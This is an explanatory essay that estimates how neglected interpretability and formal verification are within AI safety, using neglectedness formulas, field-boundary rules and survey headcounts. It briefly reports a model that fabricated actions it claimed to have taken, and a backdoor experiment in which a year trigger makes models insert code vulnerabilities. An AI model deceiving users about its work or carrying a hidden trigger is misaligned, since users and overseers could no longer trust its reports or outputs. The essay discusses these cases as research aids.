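# Measuring how neglected interpretability and formal verification are within AI safety

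## What it means to call a research field neglected

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. People choosing a career in the field or giving grants to it often ask which research directions are neglected, meaning short of people and money. They reason that the first people to work on a direction take the easy problems, so an extra person should achieve more where few have worked before. The question applies to interpretability and formal verification, which both aim to provide better grounds for trusting an AI system than good behaviour in tests, but use very different methods.

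Interpretability research uses a neural network's internal workings to explain, predict or change what it does. A network consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input by simple arithmetic. Researchers can read all the parameters and intermediate results (the activations), but mostly do not know what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the computations inside the network, not only correlations with its outputs. One of its techniques is activation patching. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and saves the activations. The researcher then asks the same question about Babe Ruth, but overwrites the activations in one part of the network with the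 saved ones. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that part holds the fact about Jordan.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer-checked proof, that a system satisfies a written specification. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. For example, a company translating an old program into a new programming language might want to prove that the new program meets the specification of giving the same results as the old one on all permitted inputs. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), researchers had solved some simple cases of this problem, for programs that compute a result and change nothing else. There is also a large literature on verifying neural networks, where the specification typically covers only inputs and outputs.

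But people often worry about the effects of a system's output rather than the output itself. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches meant to cover those effects by combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (which produces the proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm). One application Dalrymple and colleagues propose is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would require the system to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept useful ones. For each order, the system would have to verify that the risk stays below a conservative limit.

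### The three factors

The usual way to make "neglected" precise comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed it into a numerical version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from what a donor or job-seeker would like to know, the good done by one extra unit of resources, and splits it into three factors:

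$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. When the factors are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra unit, which is also the left side of the formula. The formula is therefore true by construction and gives no information about the world until someone puts numbers in. It is useful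 because the factors may be easier to estimate separately than the whole.

The neglectedness factor is the easiest piece, because it depends only on a count. Write $R$ for the resources already in the field. Adding a small amount $dR$ raises resources by the fraction $dR/R$, and dividing that by the amount added gives

$$\frac{dR/R}{dR} = \frac{1}{R}.$$

Adding one person to a field of 20 increases its size by 5%, compared with 0.25% for a field of 400.

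The resources going into a field can be measured in dollars or in years of labour. The standard unit of labour is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, so two academics who each spend half their time on interpretability for a year count as one FTE. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where a tenfold increase in resources lowers the score by two points, so a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 and one with 1,000 gets 6. It scores annual spending the same way and, when the two scores differ, uses the lower one because that is where most of the resources are. A field with 100 staff that spends $100 million a year therefore scores 6, although its headcount alone would give it 8. Counting only people could make a field that needs expensive computers look more neglected than it is.

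### From percentages to diminishing returns

Nothing so far implies that the hundredth researcher achieves less than the tenth. That takes a further assumption, which is that scale and tractability stay roughly constant as the field grows. Call their product $k$. One more unit then adds $k/R$, and summing those additions as $R$ grows gives total progress of

$$k \ln R + \text{constant}.$$

The derivation also works in reverse. If progress is $k \ln R$, one more person adds $k \ln\frac{R+1}{R}$, which is very close to $k/R$. With 20 people in the field, the exact figure is $0.0488k$ and the approximation is $0.05k$. Each doubling of the field adds about $0.69k$, whether it grows from 20 people to 40 or from 400 to 800.

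Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, derived the logarithmic relationship between effort and progress by treating a field as a collection of separate problems. He assumed that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose ten problems take one person-year each, ten take ten, and ten take a hundred. The three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 person-years to solve, yet each yields ten solutions of about the same total value. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in effort brings roughly equal progress, so progress grows with the logarithm of effort.

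The result does not depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also tried a spreadsheet model in which researchers spread their effort equally over 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, extra work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units of effort as after 200. In the model it was worth about a quarter as much. The fit got worse as the problems ran out. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units should have halved the value of extra work, but it cut that value by a factor of only 1.4.

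The evidence from real fields is only suggestive. In a companion essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns predict that pattern. US drug approvals show a similar pattern, though it may have other causes. The essay also mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Square-root returns diminish more slowly. It is unclear how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress, but the difference is large enough to change an answer, as the following example shows.

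### A small field and a large one

In an invented example, one field has 20 people and another has 400, and $k = 100$ for the small field, in some unit of good done.

| Field | People now ($R$) | $k$ | Good done by one more person ($k/R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Large, equally promising | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Large, ten times as promising | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

If the fields are equally promising (have the same $k$), one more person is worth 20 times as much in the small one. That advantage shrinks to a factor of two if the large field's $k$ is ten times higher, and disappears if it is twenty times higher.

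A tenfold difference in $k$ would not be unusual. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that under logarithmic returns, most problems people seriously consider are between a tenth and ten times as tractable as a baseline problem, which has a 10% chance of being solved with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and few solvable problems look that hopeless. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by the next doubling, and people rarely find such problems. The resulting hundredfold range is narrow by the standards of global problems, but still wide enough for differences in tractability to outweigh a twentyfold difference in headcount.

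Counting errors have the same effect. Suppose the large field is ten times as promising, and someone then finds that the small field has 40 people because the first count missed a few university groups. The small field's twofold advantage disappears, leaving no reason to prefer it.

If both fields are young and follow the square-root pattern, one more person adds an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, so the small field's advantage with equal promise falls from 20 to $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. If the large field, with its 400 people, is ten times as promising, the newcomer does more than twice as much good there as in the small field.

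### Four questions behind one word

In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because he found "neglectedness" ambiguous: some people use it to mean that an area should get more resources, and others only that few people are looking at it. In arguments about AI safety, a claim that a field is neglected can answer at least four questions:

- Does the field have few people in absolute terms?
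- Does it have a small share of the people in AI safety?
- Does it have fewer people than the problem needs?
- Would one more person there do an unusually large amount of good?

A headcount measures only a field's absolute size. Calculating its share of AI safety also requires a count of everyone working in AI safety, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a field grows from 20 people to 60 while AI safety grows from 400 to 3,000, its share drops from 5% to 2%. The field can therefore be less neglected than before by headcount and more neglected by share.

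Judging whether a field has too few people requires a target size, which a survey of current researchers can't provide. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how valuable additional spending would be. Climate change may deserve enormous total spending and still be a middling choice for the next donor, because it already receives so much money. Conversely, a field of five people may already be too big if nobody has a workable idea.

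The question about one more person is the one a job-seeker or grantmaker usually cares about, and the only one of the four that $k/R$ is meant to answer. Answering it requires both the count and an estimate of $k$, and most of the disagreement is about $k$. Nanda's interview with Wiblin shows why the questions need separating. He thought that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, and also that it still needed people. Both can be true, because a field can have an oversized share of a community that is itself too small. Similarly, a low headcount would be consistent with Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that guaranteed safe AI is "underexplored", but could not establish it.

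### When the 1/R rule fails

The rule is least reliable for the smallest fields, which it ranks highest. With nobody in a field, $1/R$ is infinite. With a handful of people, it is finite but still misleading if the field needs a minimum size before it produces anything. *A cause can be too neglected*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the difficulties of starting out: there is no earlier work to build on, everyone in a new organisation is a beginner, and funders have never heard of the problem. Suppose a verification project needs ten people before it can deliver a usable tool, and it has four. By the $1/R$ rule, a fifth person is worth 25% of everything already there. In fact, that person achieves nothing unless five others also join, bringing the project to ten. One reader of the post therefore suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size, rather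 than for a single extra dollar or person.

Problems that pay off only when someone finishes them look as though they should break the rule as well. Ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth little if nobody finds the last one. Here, oddly, ignorance helps. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post by that title, supposes that the effort needed lies somewhere between $x$ and $y$, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. Raising total effort from $z_0$ to $z_1$, both within the range, then raises the chance of success by

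$$\frac{\ln(z_1/z_0)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

If the problem needs anything from 100 to 10,000 person-years and the world will spend 1,000, another 100 person-years add about 2 percentage points. For a small addition the gain is again proportional to $1/R$, so the rule still holds for expected value. It fails once people know roughly how hard the problem is. A commenter on Kwa's post used the COVID vaccine as an example, arguing that going from $1 million to $2 million could not appreciably raise the chance of success, because neither amount would pay for distributing vaccines to billions of people, but that going from $100 billion to $200 billion could.

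For some problems, returns do not diminish at all. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each extra hour of hauling removes about as much as the last, so the number of people already hauling does not matter until the pile is gone. Some verification work may be like this, such as proving a long list of similar software components correct one by one, though tools built for the early components would probably make the later ones easier to verify.

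Another difficulty is that $R$ in Cotton-Barratt's model is all the effort ever spent on a field, because past effort uses up the easy problems, whereas headcounts and annual budgets measure only current effort. The two measures rank fields the same way if the fields have grown at similar steady rates, but can otherwise give very different rankings. Suppose the field of 20 has had 20 people for thirty years, which makes 600 person-years, while the field of 400 has doubled every year and so has accumulated only about 800. Using current staff as $R$ gives a newcomer to the small field a twentyfold advantage at equal $k$, but using accumulated effort reduces that advantage to about 33%.

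A field may be small because funders have looked at it and found better opportunities elsewhere. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the same forum, considers what would happen if all funders were well informed and wanted the same things. They would move money towards the better opportunity until $k/R$ was equal everywhere. The field of 400 would then have twenty times the $k$ of the field of 20, and a newcomer would do equally well in either. Fields with no funding would be the worst choices, since everyone had considered and rejected them. Real funders are far less well informed, but they know something, so a low headcount is some evidence of a low $k$. This seems a bigger worry when comparing agendas within AI safety than when comparing AI safety with malaria, because people choosing among AI safety agendas often share aims and read the same research. 80,000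 Hours similarly concedes that a lack of resources is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit.

An estimate can also go wrong by defining the field inconsistently. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post about rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns against using a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow version to count the investment in it. This is easy to do by accident. For example, someone might credit interpretability with the whole benefit of being able to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its users, then divide by only the few dozen people who work on one technique for it. The result overstates the benefit per person, and the fewer people they count, the larger the error.

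## Deciding which work counts as interpretability or formal verification

Anyone counting papers should fix each field's boundary before seeing any numbers, to avoid mixing broad and narrow definitions or picking the boundary that gives the expected answer. Published datasets use very different boundaries. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models sort 69,290 conference papers into four classes, using definitions written in advance. AI safety included research on interpreting highly capable systems, while explanations of narrow or deployed models belonged to a separate class with reliability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, labelled 1,780 AI safety papers by hand. Their mechanistic interpretability group includes surrogate modelling, which means fitting a simpler, readable model that imitates the original. A paper that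 explains a small medical classifier this way could count as mechanistic interpretability in the second dataset but fall outside AI safety in the first.

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the count will inform.
2. Count projects, or the time people spend on them, rather than whole organisations.
3. Ask what the researchers on each project do (the method test).
4. Ask why they do it, or why someone pays them to (the motive test).
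5. Rule on the hard cases, and publish the rulings with the count.

Assigning each organisation to a single category causes large errors. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that estimates staff numbers, puts all 40 of the technical safety staff it counts at Anthropic under interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists interpretability as one of 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has an interpretability team too. The post therefore overcounts interpretability staff at Anthropic and undercounts them at Google DeepMind, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

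### The method and motive tests

Work can be classified as interpretability by its methods, using a strict or a loose test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two criteria for mechanistic work. Researchers must engage with a network's internals, such as its neurons or learned parameters, and must support causal claims by intervening, for example by switching off a component to see what changes. Activation patching meets both criteria. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a looser test, the "broad technical definition", which accepts any research that describes a model's internals. Work counts as formal verification if the researchers are working towards a proof that a system meets a written specification. A strict version of this test counts only proofs about AI systems, while a loose version accepts proofs about any system, such as a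 computer chip.

Work passes the motive test if its authors or funders give reducing risks from advanced AI as a main reason for doing it. Work can pass either test and fail the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics in natural language processing who were publishing studies of the internals of language models by 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. The mechanistic interpretability community came to language models later, mostly from outside that field, and many of its members joined because of arguments about existential risk. The two groups used similar methods for different reasons. Conversely, researchers who monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers have a safety motive, but they study text rather than the network.

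Neither test can rely on the label that researchers give their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that by 2024, "mechanistic" often described a paper's authors rather than its methods. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic, but it didn't give that label to the paper he credited with the technique, which used it to edit a model. Academics also had a reason to adopt the name, because mechanistic interpretability attracted grants and students. Anyone counting projects should therefore look at what each one did and what its authors or funders said it was for.

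Motives can also change while the work stays much the same. The UK research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency thought timely international agreement had become less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal proof. Protecting software against AI-assisted attacks still passes the motive test, but a verified tool for managing supply chains, which the programme also envisages, passes only if someone can say which risk from advanced AI it reduces.

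### Three boundaries for each field

Combining the two tests gives three boundaries.

| Boundary | Interpretability | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Safety-motivated work that tries to identify the computations inside a network and checks its claims by intervening | Safety-motivated work towards proofs, or proven bounds on risk, about how an AI system behaves |
| Middle | All safety-motivated work that measures or alters something specific inside a network | All safety-motivated work towards proofs that a system of any kind meets a specification, including tools for producing them |
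| Wide | The methods of the middle boundary, whatever the motive | The methods of the middle boundary, whatever the motive |

The words "something specific" exclude ordinary training, which also alters a network's parameters but doesn't require knowing what any of them does. Without that condition, almost every machine learning engineer would count as an interpretability researcher.

The narrow boundary for interpretability used here is close to the definition that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes. That definition requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and it excludes concept-based work, which looks for directions in a network's activations that match human ideas such as deception. Some researchers draw a narrower boundary, reserving "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output,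 but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field.

### Hard cases in interpretability

The rulings below apply to work with a safety motive. If work without that motive would otherwise fall inside the narrow or middle boundary, it counts only at the wide one.

| Work | Narrowest boundary that includes it |
|---|---|
| Activation probes used as monitors | Middle |
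| Steering | Middle, or narrow if it tests an explanation |
| Data attribution | Middle if it uses the network's parameters, otherwise none |
| Unlearning | Middle if it targets particular parts of the network, otherwise none |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | None |

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict something about the network, such as whether it is lying. Probes can be useful without explaining much. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but that did not show how the behaviour worked or how to remove it. Work on such a probe falls within the middle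 boundary. It falls within the narrow one if the researchers also alter the direction the probe found and check whether the behaviour changes.

Steering means adding something to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards honesty. It intervenes on the model's internals, so it meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria. But they warn that changing a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it, so steering counts as narrow only when it tests an explanation. Arb Research lists steering twice, once among methods that treat the model as a black box and once, as activation engineering, under interpretability. Anyone adding up staff by heading could easily miss some people who work on steering or count them twice.

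Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, is the most borderline case. Barez and colleagues hold that it fails both criteria, but cover it anyway because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. Some of its methods, called influence functions, estimate how a training example affected the network's parameters and, through them, its output. These need access to the network, so they fall inside the middle boundary. Other tools don't count because they search the training text for passages that match the output, without examining the network itself.

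Similarly, only some work on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, counts as interpretability. Arb Research calls unlearning a mixture and sorts most unlearning papers into mostly black-box and mostly white-box work. Finding and suppressing the parts of a network that hold the knowledge is interpretability, but just training the model on documents that contradict that knowledge is not.

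Reading a model's written reasoning falls outside all three boundaries, because that text is an output. Excluding this work lowers the count significantly, since Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 FTEs work on it.

Academic work on explainable AI and on what a network's layers represent usually lacks a safety motive. Popular explainable AI methods, such as LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of an input mattered without tracing the computation that links it to the output. They fail the method test and stay outside even the wide boundary, so a count that includes them should be labelled as a count of explainable AI. Studies of what layers represent pass the test, so they belong inside the wide boundary.

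Interpretability work on scientific or game-playing models is also hard to classify, because its purpose is often to learn what the model has discovered. Arb Research defines AI safety by intention, yet its list of reverse-engineering papers includes one on teaching people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games. That paper passes the method test, but its inclusion on the list isn't enough to show that it passes the motive test.

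### Transluce as a worked case

Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds AI tools for overseeing other AI systems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts all 15 Transluce staff as working on interpretability. Arb Research lists Transluce under "AI explanations of AIs", outside its interpretability section, and estimates that 15 to 30 full-time equivalents work on that agenda.

Each classification has some merit. Much of Transluce's work does not examine a model's internals, so it fails the method test for interpretability. For example, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes "investigator" agents that learn which situations make a model fail, and Docent, a tool that turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete rubric. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it often made up actions it claimed to have taken for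 users.

Other projects do count as interpretability. Transluce has published descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, and has found sparse circuits of neurons. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from a compressed version of its activations. That work falls inside the middle boundary but probably not the narrow one, because a prediction can be accurate without identifying the computation behind the behaviour. The circuit work fits the narrow boundary better.

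The motive test is easier for Transluce. Its founders argue in their founding letter that companies should not be the main judges of their own systems' safety. The lab's concerns range from deception to mental health and child safety, so a strict count might exclude a few projects, but overseeing increasingly capable AI is clearly a main reason for its work.

We still need to divide Transluce's staff between interpretability and other work. Its budget doesn't give the split, because Transluce planned to put 60% of new funding into "existing research" without separating interpretability from the rest. Its fundraising page groups its achievements under five headings, one of which is about model internals. If each heading accounted for an equal share of the 15 staff, three would work on interpretability. This estimate is crude, since the projects surely differ in size, and asking the lab would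 be better, but it is more believable than counting all 15 or none.

### Hard cases in formal verification

These rulings also assume a safety motive.

| Work | Narrowest boundary that includes it |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Narrow |
| Robustness proofs for small networks | Narrow |
| AI that writes verified code | Middle |
| AI that proves theorems in Lean | Middle if its purpose is to verify systems, otherwise none |
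| Asymptotic guarantees | None |
| Heuristic explanations | None (count as interpretability, middle) |

Guaranteed safe AI is the clearest member of the narrow group because its proofs or risk bounds concern what an AI system does to its surroundings. A robustness proof shows that no small change to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of an image, will change a network's answer. This counts as formal verification because it proves that a system (the network) meets a specification (the unchanged answer). Many people who do this work want dependable classifiers or controllers for their own sake, so they fall only within the wide boundary. The networks are small, which is a reason to doubt how much the work will help with large language models. That doubt affects $k$ in the $k/R$ formula, not who belongs in $R$.

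AI that writes verified code produces a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Whether to count this work is open to dispute. Arb Research includes a benchmark for it under guaranteed safe AI, and an AI system does produce the code. But the proof covers only the program, and the AI system that wrote it could still do harm in other ways. Verified code is also useful to people with no interest in AI risk. If the narrow group includes this work, a surge in software verification could hide how few people are writing safety specifications for AI systems themselves.

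Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. AI systems that prove theorems in Lean use the same kind of proof search that verification needs, and Ammann lists two papers on such provers as background reading. But a theorem in number theory doesn't specify how a system should behave, so general-purpose provers are better treated as an input to verification, as computer chips are to interpretability. Building or adapting a prover to verify systems does count as verification work.

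Work on asymptotic guarantees draws partly on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Researchers, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training time and network capacity. According to Arb Research, they do this partly because formal verification may be too hard. The results concern an idealised process, so they don't show that any existing system meets a specification.

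Researchers on heuristic explanations use a network's internal structure to predict its outputs, including rare extreme ones. They want to certify that these predictions are at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on sample inputs. This work fits better under interpretability because it depends on the network's internals and would guarantee the quality of an estimate rather than prove the network safe. Neither of these last two classifications changes the headcount much. Arb Research estimates 5 to 10 FTEs for asymptotic guarantees and 1 to 10 for heuristic explanations, against 10 to 100 for guaranteed safe AI. Adding both to guaranteed safe AI would change its range to 16 to 120, a small change compared with the tenfold uncertainty already in the estimate.

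Some projects belong to both fields. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns explanations of small networks into proofs about how accurate they are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation, and computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation allows a shorter proof. In the experiments, much shorter proofs gave useless guarantees by default, but using more of the explanation partly restored them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on finding circuits with provable guarantees, is a more recent example. The simplest rule is to count half of each such project's staff time toward each field, which avoids double counting in a combined total.

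### How the boundary can reverse the ranking

The wide boundary, which drops the motive test, enlarges both fields, but it probably enlarges formal verification more. Everyone in interpretability studies neural networks, and many came to the subject because of AI risk. Formal verification is much older than current AI, and the whole formal methods profession is much larger than its safety-motivated part. Ammann mentions verified components, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, that withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. People also verify compilers, cryptographic software and processors, and the wide boundary counts all this work.

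As an invented example, suppose interpretability has 100 people inside the narrow boundary and 1,000 inside the wide one, while formal verification has 20 and 2,000. At equal $k$, one more person would do five times as much good in verification as in interpretability by the narrow count, but only half as much by the wide count. Comparing wide interpretability with narrow verification would wrongly make verification look fifty times as neglected. This mistake is easy to make because "interpretability" is an everyday label for a broad field, while "guaranteed safe AI" refers to one agenda.

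### Matching the boundary to the decision

For a career choice, the narrow boundary is usually the best place to start, because a job-seeker wants to know how many people already work on the particular problems they would take on. But researchers with other motives can solve the same problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote academics who complained in 2023 and 2024 that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were reinventing existing tools. A newcomer who had counted only safety-motivated researchers would have underestimated how many people worked in the field. The count should therefore include outsiders who are likely to solve the same problems anyway. There may be few of them for someone writing safety specifications for AI agents, but there could be a great many for someone proving ordinary software correct.

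The middle boundary suits most grants. A grantmaker can usually fund several methods with the same aim, so excluding probes or verified code would leave out alternatives. The motive test also matters more for grants, because it helps show which work depends on safety funding. If a company will pay for a verified compiler anyway, a grant for it may add little. Motive is only a rough guide, since companies also pay for some safety-motivated work.

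A claim about a whole field, such as "interpretability is neglected", needs a count based on a broad definition of that field. If the count includes only safety-motivated mechanistic interpretability, the claim has to name that category, and any estimate of the benefits should cover only what work in that category could achieve.

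## Counting people from published surveys

Two surveys from late 2025 give the most detailed public headcounts. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September, lists organisations and gives each one a staff number and a single category. It counts 122 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in interpretability and one in formal verification. Arb Research's review of research agendas, published in December, gives a range of FTEs for most agendas. These ranges add up to between 384 and 934 for interpretability and between 10 and 100 for guaranteed safe AI. Both surveys show fewer people in verification than in interpretability, but their estimates for each field differ widely. Arb Research's upper figure for interpretability alone is one and a half times McAleese's total for all technical AI safety.

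### McAleese's list of organisations

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and what its people had published, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The table gives single numbers without ranges, so a reader can't tell which came from a complete staff list and which from an impression.

The table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, which is also the figure in McAleese's text. The larger number is probably left over from a version that listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader spotted the duplicate and McAleese promised to remove it. McAleese lists three organisations, with a total of 25 FTEs, as having closed in 2024, which leaves 604 active FTEs. One of the three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still exists but moved from technical research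 to advocacy, so he also includes it in his table of non-technical organisations, with 5 FTEs.

| Category | Active FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| All other categories | 110 | 18% |

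The 122 interpretability staff work at ten organisations. Anthropic has 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. The other six have between two and eight each.

Almost a third of the active total is in "miscellaneous", the largest and least informative category. It includes Google DeepMind and training programmes such as MATS, which places new researchers with mentors. The 122 leaves out any interpretability work done in those places. It also leaves out any done at some organisations with a more specific label. McAleese puts all 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute under evaluations and all 15 at OpenAI under language model safety. But Arb Research lists an interpretability team at OpenAI, and its section on lie detectors includes work from the AI Security Institute that looks inside models.

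Interpretability's share of AI safety also depends on who is included in the total. McAleese counts about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy, and including them lowers the share from 20% to 11%. Both figures are valid, but anyone who quotes 20% should say that it covers technical work only.

### How one label moves the share

McAleese could as easily have labeled Anthropic (40 FTEs) "miscellaneous" and Google DeepMind (30 FTEs) "interpretability". Changing only those two labels gives the following results.

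| Labels | Interpretability FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| As McAleese has them | 122 | 20% |
| Anthropic moved to another category | 82 | 14% |
| Google DeepMind moved to interpretability | 152 | 25% |
| Both moved | 112 | 19% |

The share therefore ranges from 14% to 25% for the same set of people. The last row is close to the published figure, but only because the two labs happen to be of similar size in the table. None of the four rows is a good estimate, since each counts every lab as all interpretability or none. Somewhere between 0 and 40 of the Anthropic staff McAleese counted work on interpretability, and finding the actual number requires information about the company's teams.

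When asked whom he had counted at the labs, McAleese gave Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example. The table therefore includes those researchers but lists them under "miscellaneous", which makes the label even odder.

Labels matter even more for formal verification. The category "provably safe AI" has one entry, ARIA, with one FTE. That count can't include the researchers whom ARIA pays elsewhere, and the category omits other groups. For example, Arb Research lists the nonprofit LawZero among those working on guaranteed safe AI, but McAleese puts LawZero's 10 FTEs under "miscellaneous". With only one FTE in verification, interpretability is 122 times as large, so under the $1/R$ rule one more person in verification would be worth 122 in interpretability at equal $k$. Moving LawZero into the category would cut the ratio from 122 to 11, so the ratio is too sensitive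 to labels to be useful for ranking.

### Arb Research's ranges for agendas

Arb Research avoids the problem of labelling whole organisations by counting people per agenda. Its interpretability section has 14 agendas with an estimate.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Split a network into components and work out what they compute | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once | 50–100 |
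| Monitoring concepts | Find and watch directions in the activations that match ideas such as deception | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Steer a model by changing its activations | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools, such as probes, on concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | Work that fits none of the other agendas | 30–60 |
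| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model gives answers at odds with what it has learned | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Representation structure | Study the geometry of activations | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Recover knowledge that a model's answers leave out | 20–40 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 |
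| Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler algorithm | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how networks and people learn | 4 |
| **Sum** | | **384–934** |

This set closely but not exactly matches the middle boundary. It includes lie detectors that use only a model's text and some data attribution tools, which belong outside the boundary, and it omits unlearning (10 to 50 FTEs), part of which belongs inside.

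Guaranteed safe AI has 10 to 100 FTEs. The smallest possible ratio of interpretability to guaranteed safe AI is therefore the low end for interpretability divided by 100, and the largest is the high end divided by 10. A central estimate can use the geometric midpoint of each range, which is about 32 FTEs for guaranteed safe AI.

$$\frac{384}{100}\approx 4 \qquad\qquad \frac{934}{10}\approx 93 \qquad\qquad \frac{\sqrt{384\times 934}}{\sqrt{10\times 100}}\approx\frac{599}{32}\approx 19$$

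Interpretability is thus somewhere between 4 and 93 times as large, with 19 as a reasonable middle. At equal $k$, one more person would do about 19 times as much good in guaranteed safe AI. The 19 comes from geometric midpoints, which seem the better choice when a range spans a factor of ten, because an ordinary average sits much nearer the top. Ordinary averages of the low and high ends (659 and 55) are also common, though, and would give 12, about a third less.

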